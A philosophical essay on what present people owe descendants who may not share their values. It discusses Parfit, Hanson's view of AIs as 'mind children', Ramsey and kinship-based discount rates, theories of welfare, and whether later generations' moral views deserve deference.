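In *Future Generations*, John O'Neill (1993) argues that later people can help or harm us. Much of what we do succeeds only if others later take it up, so posterity can make our efforts worthwhile or leave them pointless. Most philosophers accept the opposite view, which is why they repeat a story Joseph Addison told in 1714. An old college fellow, pressed by his colleagues to do something for their successors, answered that we are always doing something for posterity, but he would like to see posterity do something for us.

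O'Neill takes his examples largely from science. The Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton is a good example, because whether he spent his later years well depended partly on what later generations did with his work. In 1843 he discovered quaternions, a kind of number with four components, and he gave most of his remaining twenty-two years to them because he believed physics would need them. By the end of the century physicists had largely chosen vectors instead, and E. T. Bell later called his chapter on Hamilton "An Irish Tragedy". But the vector methods had grown partly out of quaternions, and programmers now use quaternions to rotate objects on a screen.

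This reverses Golding's reasoning. Golding thinks that whether we owe later people anything depends on whether they will belong to our moral community. O'Neill thinks we need successors who can understand and judge what we have done, so we have a reason now to keep such a community in existence. A forecast that our descendants will be unable to appreciate science is then a reason to teach more of it rather than to give up on them.

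Successors don't have to agree with us, either. A physicist who works through an old theory, finds the mistake and replaces it has carried on the work better than a pupil who recites it. If the loyalists wrote novels about brothers and sisters, their great-grandchildren could find the characters' devotion excessive and still be excellent readers, but they would need to be able to see why it mattered to the characters.

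An Epicurean would object that nothing can harm Hamilton after his death, since he no longer exists. This follows if only what people experience can make their lives go well or badly. O'Neill contrasts this view with Aristotle's discussion of whether a dead man's fortunes can still change. The loyalists needn't settle the dispute. Hamilton wanted quaternions to be useful to physics and wouldn't have been content to believe falsely all his life that they were. People who want their projects to succeed have a reason to care about successors while they are alive, even if later failure does them no harm.

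ArtsJournal's *How Posterity Changes The Way Almost Everyone Lives* quotes Samuel Scheffler's claim that the survival of other people after our deaths, even "complete strangers", can matter more to us than our own. In one of his thought experiments, Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die peacefully of old age. In another, nobody dies early, but people can no longer have children. He expects that many people in this second case would lose heart in what they were doing. Cancer researchers, for instance, might see little point in working on a treatment that would take fifty years to develop. He connects this with what it is to value anything, since someone who values a practice or a place normally wants it to last.

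Scheffler's examples compare having successors with having none, so they don't directly test how we would feel about successors with different values. That probably depends on the project. The cancer researcher needs only that later people get cancer and want to live, as the loyalists' great-grandchildren surely will. A poet needs people who will read her language. Someone whose life's work was holding one family together needs descendants who care about that family, and if they don't, she has lost something even if the rest of humanity flourishes. Scheffler's argument therefore gives nearly everyone a reason to want humanity to go on, but it gives people a reason to want their *own* values to go on only where their projects depend on those values.

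Political institutions can connect generations with much less agreement. Janna Thompson, in *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity*, describes citizens who see themselves as continuing a tradition, maintaining an institution or righting a historical wrong. They honour the dead and make sacrifices for posterity, and their government enters agreements that later generations are supposed to keep. In the abstract of *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999), she notes that people who feel special duties to a community often feel them towards its past members too. She quotes David Miller's version of this idea, in which citizens inherit an obligation to continue their forebears' work because those forebears "toiled and spilt their blood" for the nation.

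We can test this tie on ourselves, because we are descendants whose values have changed. Britain borrowed in the 1830s to compensate slave owners, and the Treasury has said that taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015. Hardly any of those taxpayers would have approved of compensating slave owners, but they inherited the debt as citizens of a state that had promised to repay its lenders. By the same reasoning, the loyalists' great-grandchildren would remain their fellow citizens, with a claim to sound public finances and working courts, even if they thought little of their cousins.

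Thompson's account leaves gaps. Great-grandchildren who emigrate will be citizens of somewhere else, and a duty to continue the struggle for a national ideal means little to people who have stopped believing in it. People may also feel the tie strongly but be unable to act on it. O'Neill mentions peasants so poor that they must graze their land to exhaustion, because otherwise their families would have no future. Someone who judged them by the state of the soil would wrongly conclude that they didn't care about their descendants.

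### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who, in effect, disowns his future self. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and asks her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses them, and to regard the husband who remains as a corrupted later self.

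Suppose he does ask her in middle age to revoke the document. Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that her husband can't do so here, because she made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her.

Parfit's account of survival over time makes the case plausible. He distinguishes *connectedness*, the direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, intentions and character traits, from *continuity*, an overlapping chain of such links. Connectedness comes in degrees and can dwindle to almost nothing over a long life, even though the chain never breaks. If connectedness is part of what matters in survival, a man who has lost most of his ideals has survived to a lesser extent.

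That much does apply to a lineage. Suppose each generation keeps 80% of its parents' core values and nobody recovers the lost ones. Great-grandchildren then hold about half of the original values, and the tenth generation about a tenth, yet no parent finds their own children unrecognizable. If shared values are part of what ties us to descendants, the tie should weaken gradually, and the loyalists could not identify a generation at which their descendants stopped being theirs.

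Most of the rest of the nobleman's case doesn't carry over to descendants. His request is startling because we would normally count the later man as the same person. The great-grandchildren were always going to be different people from the loyalists, and insisting on this adds nothing, since we owe things to other people all the time.

The wife's promise also concerns only the land. She can refuse to sign and still nurse her husband when he is ill, and Parfit gives her no reason to do otherwise. So his example at most supports the loyalists in refusing to help their descendants undo something the loyalists had strongly wanted, but it doesn't support withdrawing care.

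The nobleman binds himself, or at least someone who remembers agreeing to it, whereas loyalists who did the same to their great-grandchildren would bind people who never had a say. The middle-aged man may also have changed his mind for good reasons, such as learning something about estates or peasants that he didn't know when he was young. When the young man asks his wife to regard any later change as corruption, he asks her to ignore that possibility in advance.

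### Descent as the tie

Robin Hanson thinks we should side with those who come after us simply because they descend from us. His Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* applies this view to artificial intelligence, arguing that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants". Many people fear advanced AIs as they would fear an invasion by powerful aliens, but Hanson replies that aliens would be competitors who already existed alongside us. He argues that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very strange ones, so an instinct to fight them because they are strange has misfired.

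Hanson extends his argument from people to AIs by using "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and that of our descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he says that for at least the last ten thousand years most human ones have been in culture. Because we want AIs to live and work among us, he argues, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, which they will tend to pass on to the AIs they help build. They will therefore carry our genes in his sense. He calls them "mind children", a phrase he borrows from the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky.

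The step from natural selection to what we should do is weak. Selection explains why we have certain instincts, but these include instincts for revenge and for favouring our own tribe, which nobody has to follow. Hanson can reply that many of his opponents are also acting on instinct, namely fear of strangers, and that he is only pointing out that this fear doesn't fit the case of AIs. That is a fair answer to someone who merely recoils from AIs, but not to someone who has thought about what she values and expects AIs to destroy it.

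Hanson's broader idea of a gene creates another problem for his argument. If culture counts as inheritance, then values are part of what descendants inherit, and descent comes in degrees. An AI that had learned our jokes, our mathematics and our concern for one another would be more fully our descendant than one that had learned only the mathematics. The loyalists' great-grandchildren would be full descendants by DNA but somewhat lesser ones by culture, while an unrelated family who had read the loyalists' books and adopted their way of life would be descendants by culture alone. Hanson wanted to show that we should favour descendants however much they differ from us, but on his own definition some differences make them less our descendants, so his position is closer to Golding's than it appears.

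He could reply that a weaker tie still counts, and that AIs will inherit a great deal from us. That seems right, and it is a good objection to anyone who classes AIs with aliens. But it doesn't settle how much support a partial descendant should get when others have a fuller claim.

Hanson compares fear of AI descendants to wanting to stop people from leaving Earth because descendants in space would one day outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. He calls this a mistake. Before anyone has left, everybody's descendants could end up in either place, so general hostility to one group makes no evolutionary sense. He allows an exception in passing for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. A parent who fears AIs could claim that exception. She already has human children, and she may expect them and their children to do badly in competition with AIs. It may be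 little comfort to her that the AIs are also her descendants, along with everyone else's, if they take her grandchildren's place.

Ordinary families suggest that descent and similarity both matter less than Hanson supposes. Adoptive parents owe their daughter everything they would owe a biological child, though she has none of their DNA. An anonymous sperm donor may have a dozen biological children, but few people think he owes each of them a home. The adoptive parents, unlike the donor, have taken responsibility for someone who depends on them. Their duty began before their daughter had any values, and it holds whatever values she develops. People who design an artificial mind that can suffer would have a similar responsibility for it, even if it came to share none of their values, because they made it and have power over it.

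## Weighing one's own descendants against the welfare of all future people

If the loyalists owe their great-grandchildren something, they still have to decide how much. Money they save for the family's future can't also pay for their own children's schooling or for malaria nets abroad. Governments face the same choice when they decide how much to spend today on preventing climate damage a century from now, and economists have a standard formula for it.

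### The Ramsey formula

Economists ask what return a project must earn before it is worth cutting today's consumption to pay for it. They call the lowest acceptable return, leaving risk aside, the *social discount rate*, r. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey published the reasoning behind this formula:

r = δ + ηg

The term ηg allows for later people being richer. g is the yearly growth of consumption, which can include leisure, health and a clean environment as well as things people buy. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. So if the great-grandchildren will be four times as rich as the loyalists, the loyalists have a reason to save less for them that is unrelated to kinship or values.

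The other term, δ (delta), is the *rate of pure time preference*, the yearly rate at which we give people's welfare less weight because it comes later, even if they are no richer than we are. As Mogensen explains, a dispute over climate policy was partly about this number. The economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of the economics of climate change, thought it indefensible to count later people for less. He set δ at 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance each year that humanity dies out.

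This seemingly small difference compounds over time. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1. Then r is 3.5% with Nordhaus's δ and 2.1% with Stern's. To prevent £1 million of damage in a hundred years, it is worth spending about £32,000 today at the higher rate and about £125,000 at the lower one.

### The impartial case against a positive δ

Nordhaus complained that Stern's view came out of the British utilitarian tradition and inherited its problems. But Mogensen notes that most moral philosophers share the view, including opponents of utilitarianism. Rawls relied on family sentiment to explain why people would save for the next generation, yet he saw no grounds for discounting welfare because of pure time preference. Simon Caney, another critic of utilitarianism, argues that a person's place in time is the wrong kind of feature to affect what she is entitled to, because it doesn't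 make her more deserving or her needs less pressing.

*Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts that people's preference for good things sooner can justify discounting within a single life. If a basketball fan would rather her team won this decade than the next, a utilitarian who counts preferences can't dismiss hers as arbitrary, since caring about the team was arbitrary in the first place. The argument doesn't extend across generations, because the people who benefit early aren't the people who would have benefited later. People may want good things to happen in their own lifetimes, but their great-grandchildren would presumably prefer those things to happen later.

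### Mogensen's argument from kinship

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument is invalid. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't believe that other people have a lower moral status, or that everyone ought to put his wife first. His reason for favouring her is agent-relative. In the same way, a woman could care more about her children than about their remote descendants without thinking that the descendants matter less in themselves. Kenneth Arrow may have been the first economist to raise this idea, and Mogensen takes his title from Stern, who called it the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction".

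Common-sense morality allows us to favour our children strongly, or perhaps our nieces and nephews if we have no children, and may require it. It also allows us to favour our grandchildren, but less, and the permitted favouritism keeps shrinking as the relationship becomes more distant. On this view, when people live doesn't matter in itself. Economists can use dates as a proxy for kinship only because later descendants are usually more distant relatives.

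Suppose a loyalist gives each of her children half the weight she gives herself, each grandchild a quarter, and so on, with thirty years between generations. This is equivalent to a δ of about 2.3% a year. The table compares the weight of one person's welfare under her rule with the weights under Stern's and Nordhaus's rates.

| Years from now | δ of 0.1% (Stern) | δ of 1.5% (Nordhaus) | Weight halves each generation |
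|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (great-grandchildren) | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| 300 (tenth generation) | 0.74 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 |

Her rule can give every generation of her descendants the same total weight, even though it gives each distant descendant very little. A descendant's weight halves with each generation, so one in the tenth counts for 1/1,024. If everyone in the family has two children and no two of her descendants marry each other, the number of descendants doubles with each generation, and she will have 1,024 in the tenth.

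Her obligations to them therefore depend on the decision she is making. A remote descendant has almost no claim when she chooses who gets her wedding ring. But if she is helping to pay for a sea wall that will protect whichever family members are alive at the time, the tenth generation as a whole counts for as much as her own children.

Mogensen uses "kinship" broadly, as anthropologists do, to mean whatever family relationships give people reason to favour one another. He doesn't say how far these depend on biology. If shared ancestry is enough, the great-grandchildren's indifference to family doesn't make them more distant kin. If kinship partly consists in people treating each other as family, they may be more distant kin than their DNA suggests. Indifference to family is unusual among differences in values, since it is hard to see how a descendant's religion or politics could make her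 less of a relative.

### Parfit's objections

Mogensen knew of only one earlier sustained criticism of this argument by a moral philosopher, which takes up less than a page in an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit denied that favouring close relatives could justify the discount rates economists normally use, though he didn't object to favouring them. One of his reasons was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict *grave harms*. If the loyalists bury a poison that will kill somebody, it doesn't matter whether the victim is their niece or a stranger.

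Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but they would see a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child. Mogensen adds that it is hard to say whom a large policy has harmed, because such policies change which people are born (the non-identity problem), but he accepts that the welfare of those people still matters.

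The trolley example shows that a parent has an extra reason not to kill her own child, but it doesn't show that her reason not to kill a stranger is weak. As kinship fades over the generations, the loyalists may lose the extra reason, but they keep the ordinary reason not to kill anyone, which already forbids them to poison people. Parfit was probably wrong that kinship makes no difference to our reasons not to harm people, but kinship still doesn't justify treating a distant death as almost nothing.

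His other objection is that kinship can't justify a *constant* discount rate. We owe some concern to everyone and extra concern to our relatives. Only the extra concern can shrink with distance, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger living today. Any constant positive rate eventually breaks this rule, and so does the halving rule in the table.

The loyalist could fix her rule by halving only the extra weight she gives her descendants over strangers. Suppose she gives a stranger a weight of 1 and her own child a weight of 100, and the extra 99 halves with each later generation. A grandchild then counts for 50.5, a great-grandchild for about 26 and a tenth-generation descendant for about 1.2. Her δ starts near 2.3% a year and falls to about 0.3% by the tenth generation. Her two children together weigh 200, while her 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation weigh about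 1,220, so that generation now counts for about six times as much as her children.

Mogensen accepts that δ must fall over time. Economists usually avoid falling rates because they produce plans that later decision-makers will want to abandon. For example, suppose our loyalist can leave money to one member of the seventh generation, or let it grow until it can do 1.6 times as much good for one member of the eighth. By her weights, the eighth generation should have it. But if the sixth generation controls the money, they will want to spend it on the seventh, who are their own children. The philosopher John Broome says such incoherence in policymaking is inconsistent with rational agency.

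Mogensen replies that we can accuse someone of inconsistency only if the conflicting attitudes belong to a single outlook. If one person believes something and another denies it, neither is inconsistent. A society consists of different people at different times, and they have different children. This seems right to me as a defence of the sixth generation, but the loyalist still has a reason to stop that generation from changing her plan.

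### Treating humanity as one family

Even if δ falls over time, kinship can't justify weights as low as those economists often use. At 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as a person today. Since descendants must not count for less than present strangers, anyone who accepts that weight must also be willing to put one of her own people ahead of 1,710 strangers. Mogensen considers this excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500.

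Kinship also gives us no reason to discount people who aren't our kin. Climate change will do most of its damage in developing countries, where both present and future inhabitants are strangers to many people in rich countries. When these people choose between cutting emissions and paying for clean water in poor countries now, kinship gives them no reason to use a positive discount rate δ. Because everyone has different relatives, no single δ will suit all the citizens of one country, let alone everyone in the world.

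To get round these last two problems, Mogensen asks what humanity should do as a group. He imagines that Hiroko's son and Nadezhda's daughter are drowning, along with Zoya, whom neither woman knows. The women can save exactly two people, and only by working together. Surely they should save their own two children. Yet neither woman has a reason of her own to prefer that pair to her own child and Zoya. Hiroko wants her son to live, but Nadezhda's daughter and Zoya are both strangers to her, so the reason to save the two children belongs to the women together.

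Humanity might have a similar shared reason to put the next generation first, because they are its children, and to give less weight to each generation after that. On this view everyone who will ever live is a descendant, so one falling δ can apply to them all. Mogensen thinks the 1/500 limit still holds, even though humanity has no living strangers to compare its descendants with. We could have discovered people on other planets, and it would be odd if our duties to our descendants depended on whether we had.

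He leaves open who belongs to this group and how the parents' separate reasons combine into a shared one. His example also depends on both mothers taking part. If Hiroko could save two people by herself, Nadezhda's love for her daughter wouldn't give Hiroko the same reason to pass over Zoya. Likewise, a rich country acting alone can't justify neglecting the great-grandchildren of the poor on the grounds that the poor care more about their children. It would need an agreement in which poor countries had a real say.

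If the loyalists took humanity's point of view, they would also have to give up favouring their own great-grandchildren over those of their neighbours, including neighbours whose families kept the old loyalty.

### Lloyd's argument from nearness in time

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Harry Lloyd (2021) defends the simpler view that nearness in time matters in itself. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two armed missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000.

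Lloyd's view, which he calls *Robust Temporalism*, is that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, so we must sometimes save a smaller number of people who are nearer in time. Mogensen uses time as a stand-in for kinship, and de-Shalit thinks duties weaken as people come to share less of a community. If distance in time didn't track kinship or shared community, Mogensen and de-Shalit would have no reason to discount the welfare of later people, but Lloyd still would, because he treats nearness in time as important in itself.

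Lloyd explains why the date should matter by comparing nearness in time to friendship, which also creates special obligations. At any moment, each of us can influence some events and not others. The woman in the bunker and the people who will be in the first town five days later can influence nearly all the same events. By the time the second missile fires, many of those events will be over. Lloyd thinks that people who share responsibility for so much of the future have a morally important relationship.

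That relationship seems very thin. Mogensen considers the similar idea that living through the same historical moment might create solidarity, as fighting in the same war does, and concludes that any resulting reasons must be very weak. Lloyd's explanation also leaves out anyone who can't have moral duties. Lloyd accepts this for beings that lack moral agency, which presumably include newborn babies. But it would be strange if nearness in time gave the woman an extra reason to save the adults in the first town but not their babies.

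The intuition about the bunker may also come from the thought that, in seventy years, somebody else might disarm the missile or the town might move. Lloyd's description rules this out, but people may not fully believe it when they answer.

Critics of discounting often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick to show that ordinary people agree with them. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and a death from pollution 100 years from now were equally bad. When Frederick offered a choice between saving 300 lives in the present generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, 80% preferred the second option.

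Lloyd argues that neither result counts against him. Two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them, and people who care about equality between generations may also care about nearness in time. He also cites other answers from the same survey. The median respondent said a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 this year. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in twenty-five years to saving 55 now and 105 later, although the second option saves ten more people and divides them more equally.

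The answer of 324 implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year, which is close to Nordhaus's. But Frederick warned that asking such a question may suggest to people that they ought to discount, and that they may doubt whether the later lives would be saved. The 54% majority is also slim. Lloyd concludes only that the survey favours discounting on balance. It seems safer to conclude that people's answers depend heavily on the question.

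Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks the weight given to later people must level off above zero. If it kept falling at a constant rate, saving one person today would eventually take priority over saving a billion people in the remote future, which he finds extremely implausible. The level at which it settles can decide where a donor should send her money. Lloyd considers someone with $3,500, roughly what it costs the Against Malaria Foundation to save a life. By the most optimistic estimate he cites, spending it on preventing extinction from biotechnology would add 500 lives in expectation, nearly all of them very far in the future. If each of those lives has a weight clearly below 1/500, she should give to the malaria charity. Lloyd finds such a weight reasonable, but Mogensen would not go below 1/500. At the pessimistic end of the same estimates, she should give to the malaria charity even if future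 lives count fully.

Some economists hope that discounting will protect people today from enormous sacrifices. Arrow calculated that without pure time preference the present generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he thought an unacceptable strain. Mogensen concedes that discounting based on kinship offers no such protection. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, whom Lloyd quotes, put the expected number of future people at a quadrillion or more. Even if each counted for only 1/500 as much as a person alive today, together they would count for as much as at least two trillion people alive today. A higher η or faster technical progress might still limit the sacrifice.

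### What is good for people with other values?

All these weights apply to welfare, so the loyalists also need to know what makes their great-grandchildren's lives go well. Suppose they save for a large house where the whole family can gather. The great-grandchildren sell it, divide the money and enjoy spending it with their friends. It isn't obvious whether the house has done them as much good as the loyalists hoped.

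The law professor Jeffrey Gaba, in *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations*, recommends judging our effects on remote generations by our own vision of a good life, without trying to predict what those generations will prefer. That may be the best we can do for people a thousand years away. But Gaba thinks we can imagine the preferences of people in the near future, and the loyalists already have a forecast of what their great-grandchildren will prefer. If the loyalists judge by their own vision, which includes close families, they will think their great-grandchildren are missing something, however happy those great-grandchildren are.

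Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of welfare. To compare them, imagine Ada, one of the great-granddaughters, in hospital at eighty. Her friends visit every day. Her brother lives nearby but never comes, and she doesn't mind.

On the first theory, *hedonism*, only pleasure and suffering count. If Ada enjoys her friends' visits as much as a loyalist would have enjoyed her brother's, she has lost nothing. Hedonism could still support the loyalists if people without family ties turned out to be lonelier, whatever those people said they valued. So the loyalists have a reason to look for evidence about loneliness before they condemn or excuse the change.

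On a *desire theory*, people fare well to the extent that they get what they want. Ada wants her friends with her and they are there, so she is doing well. The theory gives the same result as hedonism for her brother, but the two differ if Ada's friends secretly dislike her and she never finds out. Her life would feel just as good, but she would lack the real friendship she wanted.

An *objective list theory* holds that some things, such as knowledge, achievement and love, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Whether Ada is missing out depends on what is on the list. Her friendships are enough if the list contains close relationships, but if the love of brothers and sisters is a separate item, she lacks something good even though she is content. She may still have an excellent life overall, just as someone can live very well without learning to enjoy music.

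Only this last version of the list gives the loyalists grounds to pity a happy great-granddaughter who has what she wants, so they have to defend that version. Ada's generation might put freedom from unchosen ties on their own list and pity the loyalists. The loyalists could answer that a brother remembers his sister as a child and remains her brother after a quarrel that would end a friendship. Those are real advantages, but a friend from primary school also remembers her as a child, and some marriages also survive such quarrels.

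People can write their prejudices into an objective list, but that alone doesn't justify rejecting such lists. Hedonism and desire theories imply that little is wrong with the lives of Hanson's contented ems, while a list that includes leisure or a long life can explain why Alexander was uneasy.

### When our choices create the desires

Desire theories have a further problem, because the loyalists influence what their great-grandchildren will want. Suppose Ada will exist however the loyalists raise their children, but their choice will decide whether she grows up loyal to her family. If she does, she will want her brother at her bedside, and if she doesn't, she will want her friends there. Whoever she wants will come, so desire theories give the loyalists no reason to choose one upbringing over the other.

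Asking which life Ada would prefer doesn't help. If she grows up loyal, she will be appalled by the other life, and if she grows up indifferent, she will find a loyal life stifling, so she will agree afterwards with whatever the loyalists chose. Alternatively, a strict upbringing might make her long for freedom and a free one might make her long for a close family, and then she would regret whichever choice they made.

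If the loyalists compared Ada's possible lives by how many desires she satisfies in each and how strong those desires are, the surest way to give her a good life would be to make her want things that are always available. An Ada who longed for a glass of water every hour, and always got one, could score higher than an Ada who longed to write a great novel and wrote a fairly good one.

We could avoid this result by treating it as bad to frustrate a desire but neutral to create one and satisfy it. But then the safest plan would be to raise children who want as little as possible. Or we could count only the desires Ada would have however she was raised, such as her wishes for health and company. That would settle many practical questions, but not family loyalty, because her desires about that would depend on her upbringing. Asking what she would value after reflection may not settle it either.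 If she starts from the values she grew up with, a loyal Ada and an indifferent one could both think carefully and still disagree.

The loyalists have desires too, including a desire for Ada to be loyal. Perhaps their own lives go worse if she isn't, just as Hamilton's might have gone worse if nobody had found a use for quaternions. But that loss would be theirs, not Ada's. A desire theory works well for deciding what to leave to someone who will want friends more than family, but it is much less help in deciding whether to make her such a person.

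### Which kinds of disowning these views permit

Loyalists who count everyone's welfare equally can still feel less warmly towards great-grandchildren who ignore their relatives. They can also refuse to sacrifice for them if the money would do more good elsewhere, which is likely if the great-grandchildren will be rich. But they can't justify giving them less because of their values, and they can justify trying to prevent the change in values only if the great-grandchildren or others would be better off without it. Because Ada is as happy as a loyalist would be, and her desires are as well satisfied, hedonism and desire theories give no reason to think so.

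Kinship discounting lets the loyalists care less about each later generation and give it less, but never less than they owe to strangers. They may even owe their descendants more than that. Mogensen suggests that morality requires some favouritism towards closer relatives, though much less than it permits. A parent may buy her child an expensive present, or buy a cheap one and donate to poor children abroad, but she would deserve criticism if her child mattered no more to her than anyone else's. If a weaker version of this requirement extends to great-grandchildren, the loyalists would be wrong to treat them exactly like strangers.

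On Lloyd's view, the loyalists may have to help people in danger now before they help their great-grandchildren, even if they could save slightly more people by waiting. This is because the great-grandchildren will live later. But loyal and indifferent great-grandchildren would live at the same time, so nearness in time gives the loyalists no reason to prefer the loyal ones or to prevent the change.

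So none of these ways of weighting welfare justifies preventing descendants from having different values. The loyalists' best argument for prevention is that family love is good for people whether or not they want it. But then they would have to explain why they know better than their great-grandchildren what is good for those great-grandchildren.

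## Whether later generations' moral views deserve deference

The great-grandchildren might answer that they will know better because they will have another century of evidence and argument to draw on. *Deference* means giving weight to another generation's moral view because that generation holds it. A loyalist who is convinced by Ada's case against family ties has changed her mind because of the argument. She defers only if learning that Ada's generation will reject her view makes her less sure of it before she hears their reasons.

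### The case for deference

Earlier majorities made terrible moral mistakes without noticing. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably doing the same. By a moral catastrophe he means wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), happens on a large scale, and involves many members of society. American slavery is an example, since even people who owned no slaves bought what slaves produced.

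Williams first argues by induction. He suspects that every other society has oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, exploited foreigners and tortured prisoners, and that many of the people responsible sincerely believed in what they were doing. The Romans congratulated themselves on giving up human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still kept slaves and crucified people, and had no idea how much further there was to go. The first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it naive to assume that we happen to live at that moment.

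The Roman case gives us reason to doubt our own moral standards, even though it may seem odd to doubt them after using them to condemn the Romans. If we are right about the Romans, then sincere people can be terribly wrong about how to treat others, and if we are wrong about them, then we are terribly wrong ourselves despite being sincere.

His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we consider fifteen possible catastrophes, such as legal abortion, American prisons and our neglect of poor countries, and are 95% sure in each case that it is not one. If the cases are independent, the chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Often we could be making a mistake in either direction, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. There may also be mistakes that hardly anyone has thought of. Williams's example is the possibility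 that each human brain contains a second consciousness controlled by the dominant one, which would mean that America has 300 million slaves nobody has noticed.

The figure of 46% depends on the mistakes being independent. Williams thinks it is too high, partly because some of the mistakes exclude each other. If no two of the fifteen could occur together, the chance of having avoided them all would be only 25%. But mistakes can also be correlated. Someone's opinions about abortion, pigs and foreigners may all rest on one theory about whose interests count, and if the fifteen claims were either all true or all false, the chance of having avoided any mistake would be 95%. Real opinions lie between these extremes. Still, Williams expects a full list to have far more than fifteen entries, and few people can honestly claim to be 95% sure about every one.

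None of this is a reason to defer to our descendants, because their society will probably have blind spots too. We would also need to think they will be better placed to find our mistakes. Williams gives a reason to think so when he discusses the constitutional amendment that banned alcohol in the United States. Congress could have given itself the power to ban alcohol by ordinary law. Williams calls it hubris that Congress instead wrote the ban into the Constitution, so that later legislators would need a supermajority to lift it even though they would have seen its effects.

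Ada's generation will similarly know what it is like to grow old among friends instead of relatives, which the loyalists can only imagine. However, the legislators who repealed Prohibition could remember life before it, whereas Ada will know close families only from novels and old letters. Her experience will be as one-sided as the loyalists'.

Williams doesn't assume that later people will be wiser. He worries that good ideas don't reliably defeat bad ones in the United States, where many voters and legislators reject evolution despite near-consensus among experts. Unless we better understand what we are doing wrong, he says, our changes would be random and as likely to make things worse as better. He therefore wants a "War on Our Own Backwardness", in which people might accept more austere lives so that more money could go to science and education. He also wants society to save resources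 and stay flexible so that it can act quickly on what it learns. His argument supports both deferring to descendants who have learned something and helping them learn it.

### Popper against moral futurism

Some people leave out that condition. When they say that history will judge us, they treat the future's verdict as correct however it is reached. The philosopher Karl Popper called this attitude *moral futurism* and attacked it in a 1945 book on Hegel and Marx. Cranswick's *Extracts from "The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2"* includes the passage.

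Popper compared moral futurism with the view, which he attributed especially to Hegel, that the only moral standard is the one that already exists. On that view might is right, and nobody can criticize the present order, because it sets the standard for criticism. Moral futurists believe instead that "coming might is right", which still gives nobody a basis for criticizing whoever wins. A futurist may accuse a conservative of cowardice for siding with the powerful, but Popper thought the conservative could make the same charge against the futurist, who sides with tomorrow's rulers.

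He added that the present is the future of the past. If coming later made a standard right, the loyalists' values would be correct compared with their grandparents' and mistaken compared with their grandchildren's. A futurist would also have to choose which future generation to defer to. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2013), Hanson predicts that morality will probably become more like that of traditional farmers again. If he is right, a futurist who defers to people a century from now might give up on family loyalty, while one who defers to people four centuries from now might have to take it up again. Mike Thicke, an Econlib reader, objected that whether our descendants will judge us is a descriptive question. Knowing the answer wouldn't show whether we deserved their judgement.

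Popper also denied that progress is a law of nature. He quoted the historian H. A. L. Fisher, who accepted that there had been progress but warned that one generation may lose what the previous one gained. Popper pointed out that believing a prediction can help make it come true. If the loyalists tell their children that close families are disappearing, the children may see little point in staying in touch with their cousins. Ada's opinion of family ties would then be partly a result of the forecast, so it would be a mistake to treat it as something her generation had discovered.

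In *Popper's Ethics*, Lütge says Popper believed that some conceptions of morality are better than others, that we can criticize norms by their consequences, and that experience can bring moral progress. Popper could therefore have agreed with Williams about Prohibition. The later legislators deserved a hearing because they had seen what the ban did, not because they were born later.

### Would the Greeks be glad?

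Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. As Carlsmith argued, this proves little, because people judge the process that formed their values by those same values, so nearly everyone approves of it.

We would learn more from regret than from gratitude, since the loyalists should expect Ada's generation to be grateful whether or not the change was for the better. Some people do wish their parents had made them more patient or less fond of money. If Ada's generation wished that someone had taught it to love its relatives, the loyalists would have good evidence that something had gone wrong.

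Carlsmith's test was whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, they had left our values alone. Aristotle taught that some people are slaves by nature. If he would give up that belief once someone explained what was wrong with it, then forcing later generations to keep slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

It is hard to say whether Aristotle would have rejected slavery after learning the relevant facts. Popper points out that there was a movement against slavery in Athens, and that we know about it mostly because Aristotle denounced it. He had therefore heard arguments against slavery and rejected them. But his defence relied on the factual claim that slaves lack the faculty of reasoning, which he might have dropped if he had met enough former slaves who had become scholars or run businesses.

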